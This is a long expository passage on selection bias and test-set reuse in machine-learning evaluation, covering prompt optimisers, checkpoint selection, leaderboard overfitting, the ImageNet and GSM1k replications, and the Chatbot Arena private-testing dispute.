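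Hu and Tang then examined GEPA and MIPROv2, two published tools for optimising prompts. With 16 validation items, GEPA's gain on TREC was 38.8 points on the validation items and 19.2 on held-out items. On Banking77, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. On GSM8K, a prompt with a reported gain of 6.2 points was 0.9 points worse than the original on held-out items. With 256 validation items, the validation and held-out gains were within 3 points of each other. GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so these findings don't put them in doubt.

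GEPA also shows that a prompt can be a good choice even when its score is badly inflated. In longer runs with equal evaluation budgets, GEPA's held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation items and 19.0 with 256. The smaller set made each comparison noisier but left enough budget to try 91 prompts instead of 9. MIPROv2, which searches a fixed pool of instructions, did better on TREC with the larger set, gaining 11.4 points instead of 5.8. On Banking77 with 16 items, MIPROv2 returned prompts 1.6 points worse than the original, although its validation scores implied a 5-point improvement.

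All these experiments select among prompts while the model's weights stay fixed. Rewriting a prompt can change many answers at once, whereas neighbouring checkpoints usually give more similar answers, and developers often test them on more than 16 questions. The statistical argument applies to both kinds of selection, but the figure of 13 to 20 points isn't a reliable estimate for checkpoints.

### Measurements on training checkpoints

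Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) provide the most direct evidence on weights in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and saved between 10 and 31 checkpoints per run. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 points, but much of it may be noise rather than a gain available from choosing well. Ten equally good checkpoints with 60% accuracy, tested on 500 questions with errors correlated at 0.75, would show a gap of about 3.4 points by chance alone.

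Chang and colleagues next chose checkpoints using validation sets of different sizes and tested the choices on separate questions. In 60 mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56). With the full set, the chosen checkpoint was 0.01 points better than the final checkpoint (interval −0.33 to 0.35). They repeated the experiment on 12 new runs with common-sense questions, using up to 1,024 for validation. The larger set improved accuracy by 0.87 points, but the chosen checkpoint's 0.09-point advantage over the final one was again too small to establish.

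Choosing a checkpoint by the wrong measure did more harm than choosing on too few examples. In the mathematics runs, the checkpoints with the lowest validation error in predicting the reference answer's tokens were 0.70 points less accurate than the last checkpoint, which a developer could have used without any selection.

Selecting a checkpoint helps more when a run deteriorates before it ends. For one of the two agents in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the checkpoint with the best proxy score beat the last one by 1.4 to 3.2 points on separate benchmarks in five fields. For the other agent, the last checkpoint also had the best proxy score. With three seeds, differences of this size are suggestive at best, but a developer who always kept the last checkpoint would have no protection against a run that deteriorated.

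The inflation in reported scores also seems modest when the test is long and the candidates are similar. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship-navigation benchmark that involves no language models, compared two ways of choosing among each run's last ten checkpoints, one using the test data and the other using only a separate month of data. It scored both choices on the same later episodes. Choosing on the test data raised the score by 0.13 points on average and 0.32 at most. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) chose among eight checkpoints using half of 100 prompts and scored the choice on the other half, over 200 random splits. The average held-out rate was within 0.3 points of the reported figure.

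The effect can be larger in reinforcement learning, where scores rise and fall more during a run. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that most papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards don't state how they chose their checkpoint. It recomputes its own results under three selection rules. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark gave averages 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than stopping every run at the same point. Some of that difference may be real, since performance can decline later in a run. But a row of results chosen this way could come from three different models, so there may not be a single model that achieves all the scores in it.

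Published improvements can also be smaller than the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on mathematics benchmarks for their family of models. In the retest, the best OpenRS version on AIME 2024 scored 31.3%, against 28.7% for the starting model. That 2.6-point gain is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.9 points with ten seeds per model. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%, and its gains held up across benchmarks.

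The retest does not prove that the winner's curse caused the missing points, because Hochlehnert and colleagues also standardised the prompts, software and answer lengths, any of which can change a score. The models were also small ones from early 2025. The findings apply to today's larger models only where developers still rely on tests of 30 or 40 questions, on which a single run remains as noisy as the formula implies.

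### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction is to multiply the winner's lead over the average by h². A developer can estimate h² from results on individual questions, by comparing the observed spread in the candidates' scores with the spread that noise alone would produce. In the first example the two spreads are equal, so h² is zero and the best estimate for each of the 20 checkpoints is their average score.

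When Hu and Tang applied this to single decisions with 16 items, it brought the average estimate within 0.6 points of the held-out result, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. Over 151 complete runs, it removed most of the average overstatement. But in particular settings the error still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, because an error common to all candidates does not affect the differences between their scores. A reader who sees only the winning candidate's score in a league table also cannot apply shrinkage, because it requires the spread of scores across candidates.

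Averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints reduces the fluctuation within a run. Heineman and colleagues replaced a model's final score with the mean score of its last few checkpoints, and measured how often the ranking of two small models, trained on different data, predicted the ranking of two larger ones. On the average of 30 benchmarks, the share of correct predictions rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. The gain is modest, but it takes little extra computation because the checkpoints already exist. Averaging cannot remove luck with the questions, however, because every checkpoint is tested on the same ones. Users also receive a single set of weights, whose score may differ from the mean.

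A developer can remove the bias by choosing the checkpoint on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half. Splitting the 200 questions into two sets of 100 makes the reported score less precise, raising its standard error from 3.5 points to 4.9, and leaves fewer questions for choosing the checkpoint. Chang and colleagues use such splits to measure the bias. They compare the chosen checkpoint's lead over the final checkpoint on the half used to choose it with its lead on the other half, and call the difference same-item optimism.

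Developers can also choose a checkpoint without using any test questions. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes picking the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the training problems about which the model was least certain. In the paper's experiments, this matched or beat selection on validation data. If the result holds more widely, developers could save all their held-out questions for the final report.

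Repeated splitting uses the questions more efficiently than a single split. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a protocol for reporting results after a search over prompts. It starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of questions that the search never used. It divides the pool into halves ten times. Each time, it uses scores on one half to weight every prompt on the shortlist, then scores the weighted mixture on the other half. The final estimate is the average of the ten mixture scores. To get a confidence interval, SIREN randomly reweights the questions 2,000 times without repeating the search.

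Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The highest-scoring prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of that value. But SIREN and the reference value both use the same weighted mixture of shortlisted prompts, and the weights in these tests were nearly equal. For example, two prompts that score 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. SIREN therefore estimated roughly the average quality of the shortlist, while a developer would normally deploy the best prompt on it.

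One of the baselines in the same tables gives a better estimate of the winner's curse. It also used ten splits, but picked a single winner on one half and scored it on the other. The naive score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above this baseline on average, so most of the gap of up to 3.1 points came from the difference between the winner and the mixture.

This changes the conclusion for a model called Yi-1.5. Its default prompt scored 19.6% in mathematics, and at one search budget the best new prompt scored 21.4%. Zhang and colleagues count that improvement as an error because their reference value was 19.3%. But choosing the best prompt on one half of the data and testing it on the other half gave 21.1%, so a developer who deployed it would probably have gained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences are not purely estimation error. Their method's guarantees also require a fixed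 shortlist and smooth weights, and their intervals were less reliable when they picked a single winner from nearly tied prompts.

The simplest remedy is to set some questions aside. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the final one on 64 items the loop had never used, which took a tenth of the compute of the search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. A single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points, as much as many of the gains it is meant to confirm. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, cutting it to 2 points would take about 520 items. The estimate also stays unbiased only as long as nobody uses those items to decide what to try next.

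## What happens when one test set is used again and again

The winner's curse arises even when a test set is used for only one choice. A popular benchmark guides thousands of choices by many teams over several years, and most of these teams have seen earlier scores on the same questions. This can lead to adaptive overfitting, in which models come to suit those particular questions and their scores stop predicting performance on new ones. In theory, this can ruin a test set quickly. Image benchmarks and data-science competitions have held up much better than the theory guarantees, but the reasons apply only partly to language models.

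### Why seeing earlier scores matters

Suppose a test has n independent questions, and someone fixes k models before seeing any scores. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value. It puts the chance that one model's score is wrong by more than ε at no more than 2exp(−2ε²n). In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) add these chances up over all the models, so the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). The limit on the largest error therefore grows like √(log k / n). With 500 questions and 95% confidence, that limit is 6.1 points for one model, 9.1 for 100 and 10.3 for 1,000.

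This calculation fails once developers design models after seeing earlier scores, because the models then depend on the test questions. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count the possible score histories in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. A score on n questions can take n + 1 values, so by the time a developer designs the k-th model there are (n + 1)^(k−1) possible histories, and each could lead to a different model. A guarantee has to cover all of them. The logarithm of their number is about k·log n, so the error bound grows like √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. For 100 models and 500 questions the bound is about 79 points, which is too large to be useful.

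A weak guarantee doesn't mean that scores will be misleading, but Blum and Hardt give a simple scheme that inflates them. On a test with yes-or-no answers, a participant submits k lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority vote of the kept lists on each question. A list that scores 52% agrees with the answer key slightly more often than not, so each of its guesses is weak evidence about the correct answer. The majority vote combines this evidence across lists, which raises the score.

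With 500 questions, the kept lists get about 51.7% of the answers right on average. The table compares the expected score of their majority vote with that of the luckiest single list. True accuracy is 50% in every case because the guesses contain no information about any other question.

| Random lists submitted | Score of the luckiest list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 53% |
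| 100 | 56% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 99% |

The highest-scoring list's margin above 50% grows roughly with the square root of log k, as it would for any models fixed in advance. The vote's margin grows faster, roughly with the square root of k, until the score approaches 100%. Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to produce this faster growth.

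An analyst can make the same mistake without trying to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, split into a training half and a held-out half. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. A developer who tests data sources one by one on a benchmark, combines the best ones and reports the mixture's score on the same benchmark runs a similar risk.

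### Limiting what each score reveals

Both examples depend on getting a precise score for every attempt. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder, the organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the participant sees the previous best again. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many models the participant submits. This keeps the number of possible sequences of published scores small, so the bound on the error grows only with the logarithm of k.

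For k submissions and n questions, the guaranteed error bound is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which shrinks slowly as the test gets longer. With 1,000 submissions and 500 questions, the bound is about 30 points, ignoring constant factors, so it offers little protection on a small test. Blum and Hardt also propose a version that calculates the margin from the data, as the standard error of the difference in score between the new submission and the best one so far. If one model is right and the other wrong on 12% of 500 questions, the margin is about 1.5 points.

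In simulations with 4,000 public labels, this version limited the attack's score to about that of the luckiest random list. Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. The rankings barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm, but the rerun can't show that it helps because the contest had shown little overfitting to begin with.

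Later work found weaknesses. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set size needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. Language-model benchmarks often have only a few hundred questions, and teams that read each other's published results resemble one participant with many accounts.

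The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues uses an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the analyst learns little about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

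In the random-attribute experiment, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points prevented the false 63% result. When 20 of the attributes carried a signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. Thresholdout would probably work less well for a language model, because the model's score on web text is a poor predictor of its score on an exam, and frequent large differences between the two scores would exhaust Thresholdout's budget.

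Both methods also need an organiser who holds the answers and controls every reply. Many language-model benchmarks publish their answers, so a developer can score any number of checkpoints in private and see every result in full.

### New test sets for old image benchmarks

If adaptive overfitting were common, it should have appeared on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same source collection, and two graduate students labelled them. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals and paid crowdworkers to check them using the original instructions.

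Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error was only about 1 point, too small to explain the drop. But the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model stayed first, falling from 98.4% to 95.5%. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

A gain of 1 point on the old test went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. A CIFAR-10 model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old images, for example, would typically improve from 79% to 88% on the new ones. This suggests that researchers had not merely been fitting the old test, since later models should then have gained less on the new test than on the old one.

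Recht and colleagues therefore blame most of the drop on a difference in difficulty. For ImageNet, they made three test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying how often crowdworkers had agreed that an image showed its supposed subject. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the lowest agreement, which they used for their main comparison, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest. This seemingly minor choice moved scores by about 14 points, even though they had removed incorrect images from all three sets. It remains unclear why the main set was so much harder than the original, since agreement was about the same on both (0.73 and 0.71).

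The steep slopes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a harder test spreads out models that had crowded near 100%. Recht and colleagues propose a simple model of difficulty that allows a fairer check. It converts each accuracy to a position on a normal curve, where a uniformly harder test should lower every model by the same distance. The seven CIFAR-10 models in their main table drop by 0.42 to 0.47 standard deviations, and the best ones don't drop further than the rest. On ImageNet, the drop grows from 0.31 for AlexNet, an early neural network, to 0.36 for the model that had ranked first. If that model had dropped only as far as AlexNet, it would have scored 73.7% instead of 72.2%. Either adaptive overfitting or a change in the mix of easy and hard images could explain the 1.5-point difference.

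Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that their design can't rule out overfitting that affects every model about equally. Testing for that would require drawing the old and new questions at random from the same pool.

### The Kaggle competitions

Kaggle usually splits a competition's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part. The public leaderboard shows scores on the public part during the competition, and scores on the private part decide the winner at the end. When the split is random, a systematic gap between public and private scores is evidence of adaptive overfitting.

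In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked at all submissions, then at the top 10% by public score. For contests scored by accuracy, they also tested whether the gaps between the two scores were larger than chance would produce. They found little sign of overfitting. The evidence was less clear among the top submissions, but the effects were typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy.

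Most of the exceptions had an obvious cause. Two contests had small test sets, one with 400 public and 100 private items and the other with 209 of each. The organisers of a third, about decoding brain recordings, had split the test set by human subject instead of at random. Such cases probably also explain some of the large gaps in *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which picks out the contests where public and private scores differ most.

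Competitors sometimes tune deliberately to the leaderboard. In a 2014 contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, one team was first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private ones. A fall in rank alone would have been weaker evidence, because small random differences can reshuffle closely matched teams, as Roelofs and colleagues point out.

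Kaggle's results also come from contestants with a strong reason not to overfit, because the private score decides the prize. Kaggle limits how often they can submit, whereas a language-model developer can score models on a public benchmark without limit, and the public score is often the one that customers see.

### Why the damage was so small

Test set size explains much of this. ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers used as the test, has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that someone could choose 257,397 models in advance, each with 75.6% accuracy, and measure them all to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error at that accuracy is 1.9 points, so the test could not measure even one model that precisely.

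Models also make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When models are this similar, a developer has fewer chances to find one that scores unusually well by luck. Accounting for this similarity quadrupled the number of models that researchers could safely compare on ImageNet. For models fixed in advance, however, the error grows so slowly with their number that a fourfold increase changes it very little. Similarity may matter more in adaptive searches, where the worst case is far more severe, but the proof there depends on assumptions about every model the developer might have tried.

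Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers' own habits protect the test. Researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore small differences and failed attempts, are in effect following the Ladder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that overfitting also becomes harder as the number of classes grows. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, whereas many language-model exams offer four options per question. Recht and colleagues could not tell from their data which explanation was right, and several probably contribute.

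### Language models

The image researchers usually kept the training set fixed and changed the model's design. Language-model developers also choose the training data, which gives them many more ways to fit a model to a test, and the data may contain the test itself. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports an extreme case in which versions of GPT-2, a small and outdated model, were deliberately overfitted to parts of HELM Lite, a public collection of tests. These models reached strong leaderboard scores on medical and legal questions, among others, without any meaningful ability to generalise.

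The closest counterpart to the ImageNet study is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It tested models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. In the latest version of the paper, accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse on them at almost every size. Many of the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. On tests of this length, chance could explain a gap of 1 or 2 points but not one of 8.

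Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). This suggests that some had partly memorised the old test, but it leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. Selecting training data or checkpoints by GSM8K score could account for some of the rest. A rebuilt test can't separate the two causes, because both raise the old score and leave the new one unchanged. The 2024 results also don't show how current models would do. Wu and colleagues later found that a Qwen model could complete more than half of the problems in MATH-500 from memory, which suggests that memorisation was still a problem after GSM1k.

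Hu and Tang's prompt experiments come closer to isolating reuse, because the model's weights never change. Each loop scored up to 80 candidate instructions on the same selection set. If the candidates had been equally good and their errors independent, picking the best of 80 once would have inflated its score by up to 30 points with 16 items and 7.6 points with 256. The observed gaps were smaller, at 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256, so the effect of adaptive reuse stayed well below its theoretical worst case in these loops.

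Reuse can still produce apparent gains when little real improvement remains. Hu and Tang restarted the loop with a newer model and an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, the reported gains over the first four runs on each task averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, of which 4.3 and 1.8 were real. Drawing a fresh selection set in every round did not improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it, but that test had only three runs.

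## Private testing of model variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can hill-climb on Chatbot Arena by testing several versions of a model there and releasing the one that voters prefer, even though users write new prompts every day and there is no fixed set of questions to overfit. In 2025, researchers at Cohere Labs argued publicly that this practice had distorted the ranking, and LMArena, which runs the platform, disputed their claim. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between two different gains.

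### From votes to ratings

On the Arena, a user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for one answer or declares a tie. The platform then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

A model's share of wins would be a poor rating, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The platform instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength, β, and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

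P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Software estimates each model's strength, β, by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the operators can choose a convenient scale. The Arena score is 1000 + (400/ln 10)β. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91%.

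The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number describes a model's strength against every opponent, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. It also assumes that a chain of battles links all the models and that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs. Arena can correct some biases by adding terms to the formula. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that voters in a new type of battle favoured the answer on the left, an effect that Arena now estimates and removes. Arena also reweights battles to account for showing some models more often than others. Neither correction helps when a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best score, because the developer makes that choice after the scores are calculated.

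Ratings also vary by chance. A vote between two equally strong models is like a coin toss, and its Fisher information about β (a measure of how much one observation narrows an estimate) is 1/4. After n such votes, the standard error of β is therefore 2/√n. One unit of β is about 174 Arena points, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√n, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

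### How a private test works

Under LMArena's policy of September 2025, a developer supplies an unreleased model, and LMArena adds it to the Arena under a codename (LMArena, 2025). Users compare it with public models in ordinary battles. The test continues until the rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. LMArena then shares the results privately with the developer and removes the model. Developers may test several variants this way. If they release one, LMArena publishes its score on the leaderboard and keeps the other scores private.

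Under LMArena's earlier practice, a model could appear on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. The votes a developer used to choose a variant therefore also counted towards its public score, which is how a winner's curse arises.

Arena presents this kind of selection as a benefit, telling users in its FAQ that when they vote on codenamed models, "your voice can directly influence which models move forward". Votes used this way act as an implicit reward.

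### The variants that Cohere Labs found

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers at Cohere Labs, several universities and the Allen Institute for AI analysed 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Cohere has a stake in the findings because its models compete on the leaderboard. The study began after the researchers noticed that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few battles.

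LMArena's published data leave out private models, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. They prompted the models to identify themselves, which also caused the platform to discard those votes. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They attributed another 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. They found 16 more from Meta on the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The abstract of the Cohere Labs paper in the NeurIPS programme attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider".

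Models don't always report their own origin reliably. Some of LMArena's experimental systems, for example, replied that they were ChatGPT. But LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants. A more serious limitation is that Cohere Labs could not see the private scores. The count shows that Meta had many variants to choose from, but not that it released the highest scorer or that all 27 were candidates for the same release.

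The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Cohere Labs calls it an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere evaluate nine pre-release models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

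An early version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* describes anonymous testing. But LMArena promised that a future version would explicitly allow developers to test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

### Two tests with Cohere's own models

Cohere Labs then tried private testing itself. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of the model Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,052, with a confidence interval of about 21 points on either side, and the other scored 1,069, with a similar interval. Four other models scored between them.

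LMArena correctly answered that the intervals overlap and that the difference is within the expected noise. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But Cohere Labs' argument doesn't depend on the gap being unusual, because a developer who can publish the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average from luck alone.

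Cohere Labs also submitted two different checkpoints of Aya Vision 32B that had both done well on internal measures. One scored 1,097, with an interval of 25 to 29 points on either side, and the other scored 1,059, with an interval of 18 to 23. Nine models had scores between them. These intervals overlap too, but the difference could still be real. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The evidence may be weaker than this suggests, because Cohere Labs describes the two scores as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained", so the researchers may have picked them because they were far apart.

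### How much of the gain is luck

Cohere Labs also simulated how much a developer can gain by choosing the best of many variants, but the paper's results are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Both figures remain in the revised version of May 2025. They cannot come from the same assumptions, since more variants should bring a larger gain. Measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first figure, but only about 27 to produce the second.

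LMArena objected that Cohere Labs had chosen the variance arbitrarily. The criticism is fair because the gain depends directly on how much the variants differ, and Cohere Labs had no private scores to measure this with. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive.

An estimate of this size makes sense if all 50 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The highest of 50 scores is then on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, which is about 14 points with a standard error of 6.3. Cohere Labs gives 17.7 for the same case because it uses the upper limit √(2 ln N) instead of the expected maximum. LMArena's figure is slightly below 14, but ties could explain the difference. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, it adds less noise than a win or a loss. With ties in about 40% of battles, the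 estimate would fall to 11 points.

LMArena is also right that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in, but how fast it shrinks depends on whether the platform keeps the pre-release votes. If it adds 3,000 fresh votes to the original 3,000, the expected overstatement falls from 14 points to 7. Reducing it to 1.4 would take 27,000 fresh votes. If the platform discards the pre-release votes, the bias disappears as soon as it recalculates the score.

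### What fresh votes do not remove

The model variants that developers test differ in their training data or settings, and voters like some more than others. Suppose that the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. After 3,000 votes each, noise increases the standard deviation of the measured scores to 16.3 points. The best measured score among 27 variants is on average 2.0 standard deviations, or about 33 points, above the mean. True differences account for 85% of the variance in measured scores, so about 28 of those points would on average remain however many new votes the variant received.

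The table shows the result for other amounts of true variation, again for the best of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's measured lead | Part that remains with fresh votes | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The standard deviation of 15 points is an assumption. It is compatible with the 38-point gap between the two Aya Vision checkpoints, but one pair is too few to establish it. The 28-point advantage is also relative to an average variant. Developers without access to private testing would still use other measures to choose a good variant, so the advantage of testing on the Arena is probably smaller.

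A lead of 28 points means that the chosen variant would win about 54% of blind votes against an average one. With enough fresh votes, the score accurately measures how well the released model does with voters, so Cohere Labs is misleading when it describes the lasting part of the gain as a selection bias that does not vanish. LMArena's claim that the effect diminishes to zero is also incomplete, because only the part of the gain due to luck disappears. LMArena regards any lasting gain as an improvement in the model and argues that "A good benchmark should help people find the best model."

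The dispute is therefore about whether appeal to Arena voters is the same as quality. In LMArena's favour, voters write their own prompts and don't know which model they are judging, so a variant that wins more of their votes is probably more useful to people like them. But they may not be typical of a company's customers. One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer. Cohere Labs notes that Arena users are disproportionately developers and that prompts cannot exceed 12,000 characters, which excludes some longer tasks.

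The earlier three-part division of a score also applies here. If half of the variance in true Arena scores came from general capability and half from tastes specific to the Arena, about 14 of the 28 points would carry over to other uses. Nobody has measured the actual division for private variants, and it could not be measured by collecting more Arena votes.

Private testing also affects comparisons between companies. Cohere Labs simulated two families of models in which the weaker family came out ahead because its developer could choose among several variants, while the other developer submitted only one. The ranking of the two released models may still be right, since voters may prefer the winner, but it wouldn't show that the winner's developer generally builds better models. LMArena responds that all developers have the same right to test and that larger laboratories submit more models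 because they develop more. But an equal right to test doesn't give a small laboratory the means to train 27 serious candidates.

### How few votes separate the leaders

Small gains matter because the top models often have nearly equal scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), researchers at MIT and IBM looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would have taken far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence and recalculated the ratings without the most influential ones.

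Two votes out of 57,477 were enough to make two versions of GPT-4 trade places at the top, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both votes, a leading GPT-4 version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. The researchers checked these votes with a strong judge model, which rated both preferences as unusual.

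Upsets change a rating more than expected results do because the Bradley-Terry model adjusts ratings according to the gap between the actual and predicted results. When a language model has a predicted 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent. Even so, removing two such losses from a language model with 3,000 votes would change its score by only about 0.4 points, compared with a standard error of about 6. The two versions of GPT-4 must therefore have been almost exactly tied.

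The finding is a good reason to ignore the order of two nearly tied models, but it doesn't show that two votes could move a model far up the ranking. Arena's ranking method partly accounts for near-ties by considering the confidence intervals around the scores. A company that advertises first place may leave those intervals out.

Other rankings based on the same statistical method were also fragile. The researchers could change the leader by removing 28 of 29,845 votes in an arena for image understanding, or 61 of 24,469 in one for web search. Removing 9 of 49,938 judgements was enough in a version of Chatbot Arena with AI judges, so human error wasn't the only possible cause. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was more robust. The researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%, to change the leader.

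### Unequal shares of votes and prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. Developers who host their own models see every prompt that Arena users send to those models, and each extra variant brings in more prompts. In Cohere Labs' experiment, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Cohere Labs estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose licences may restrict their use, and 8.9% went to 41 fully open-source models. LMArena complained that Cohere Labs' paper had understated the share of open models by leaving out the open-weight ones, and put the combined share at 40.9%. In the revised paper the two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. The two sides still disagree about whether the division is fair.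 LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the largest laboratories often had several of them.

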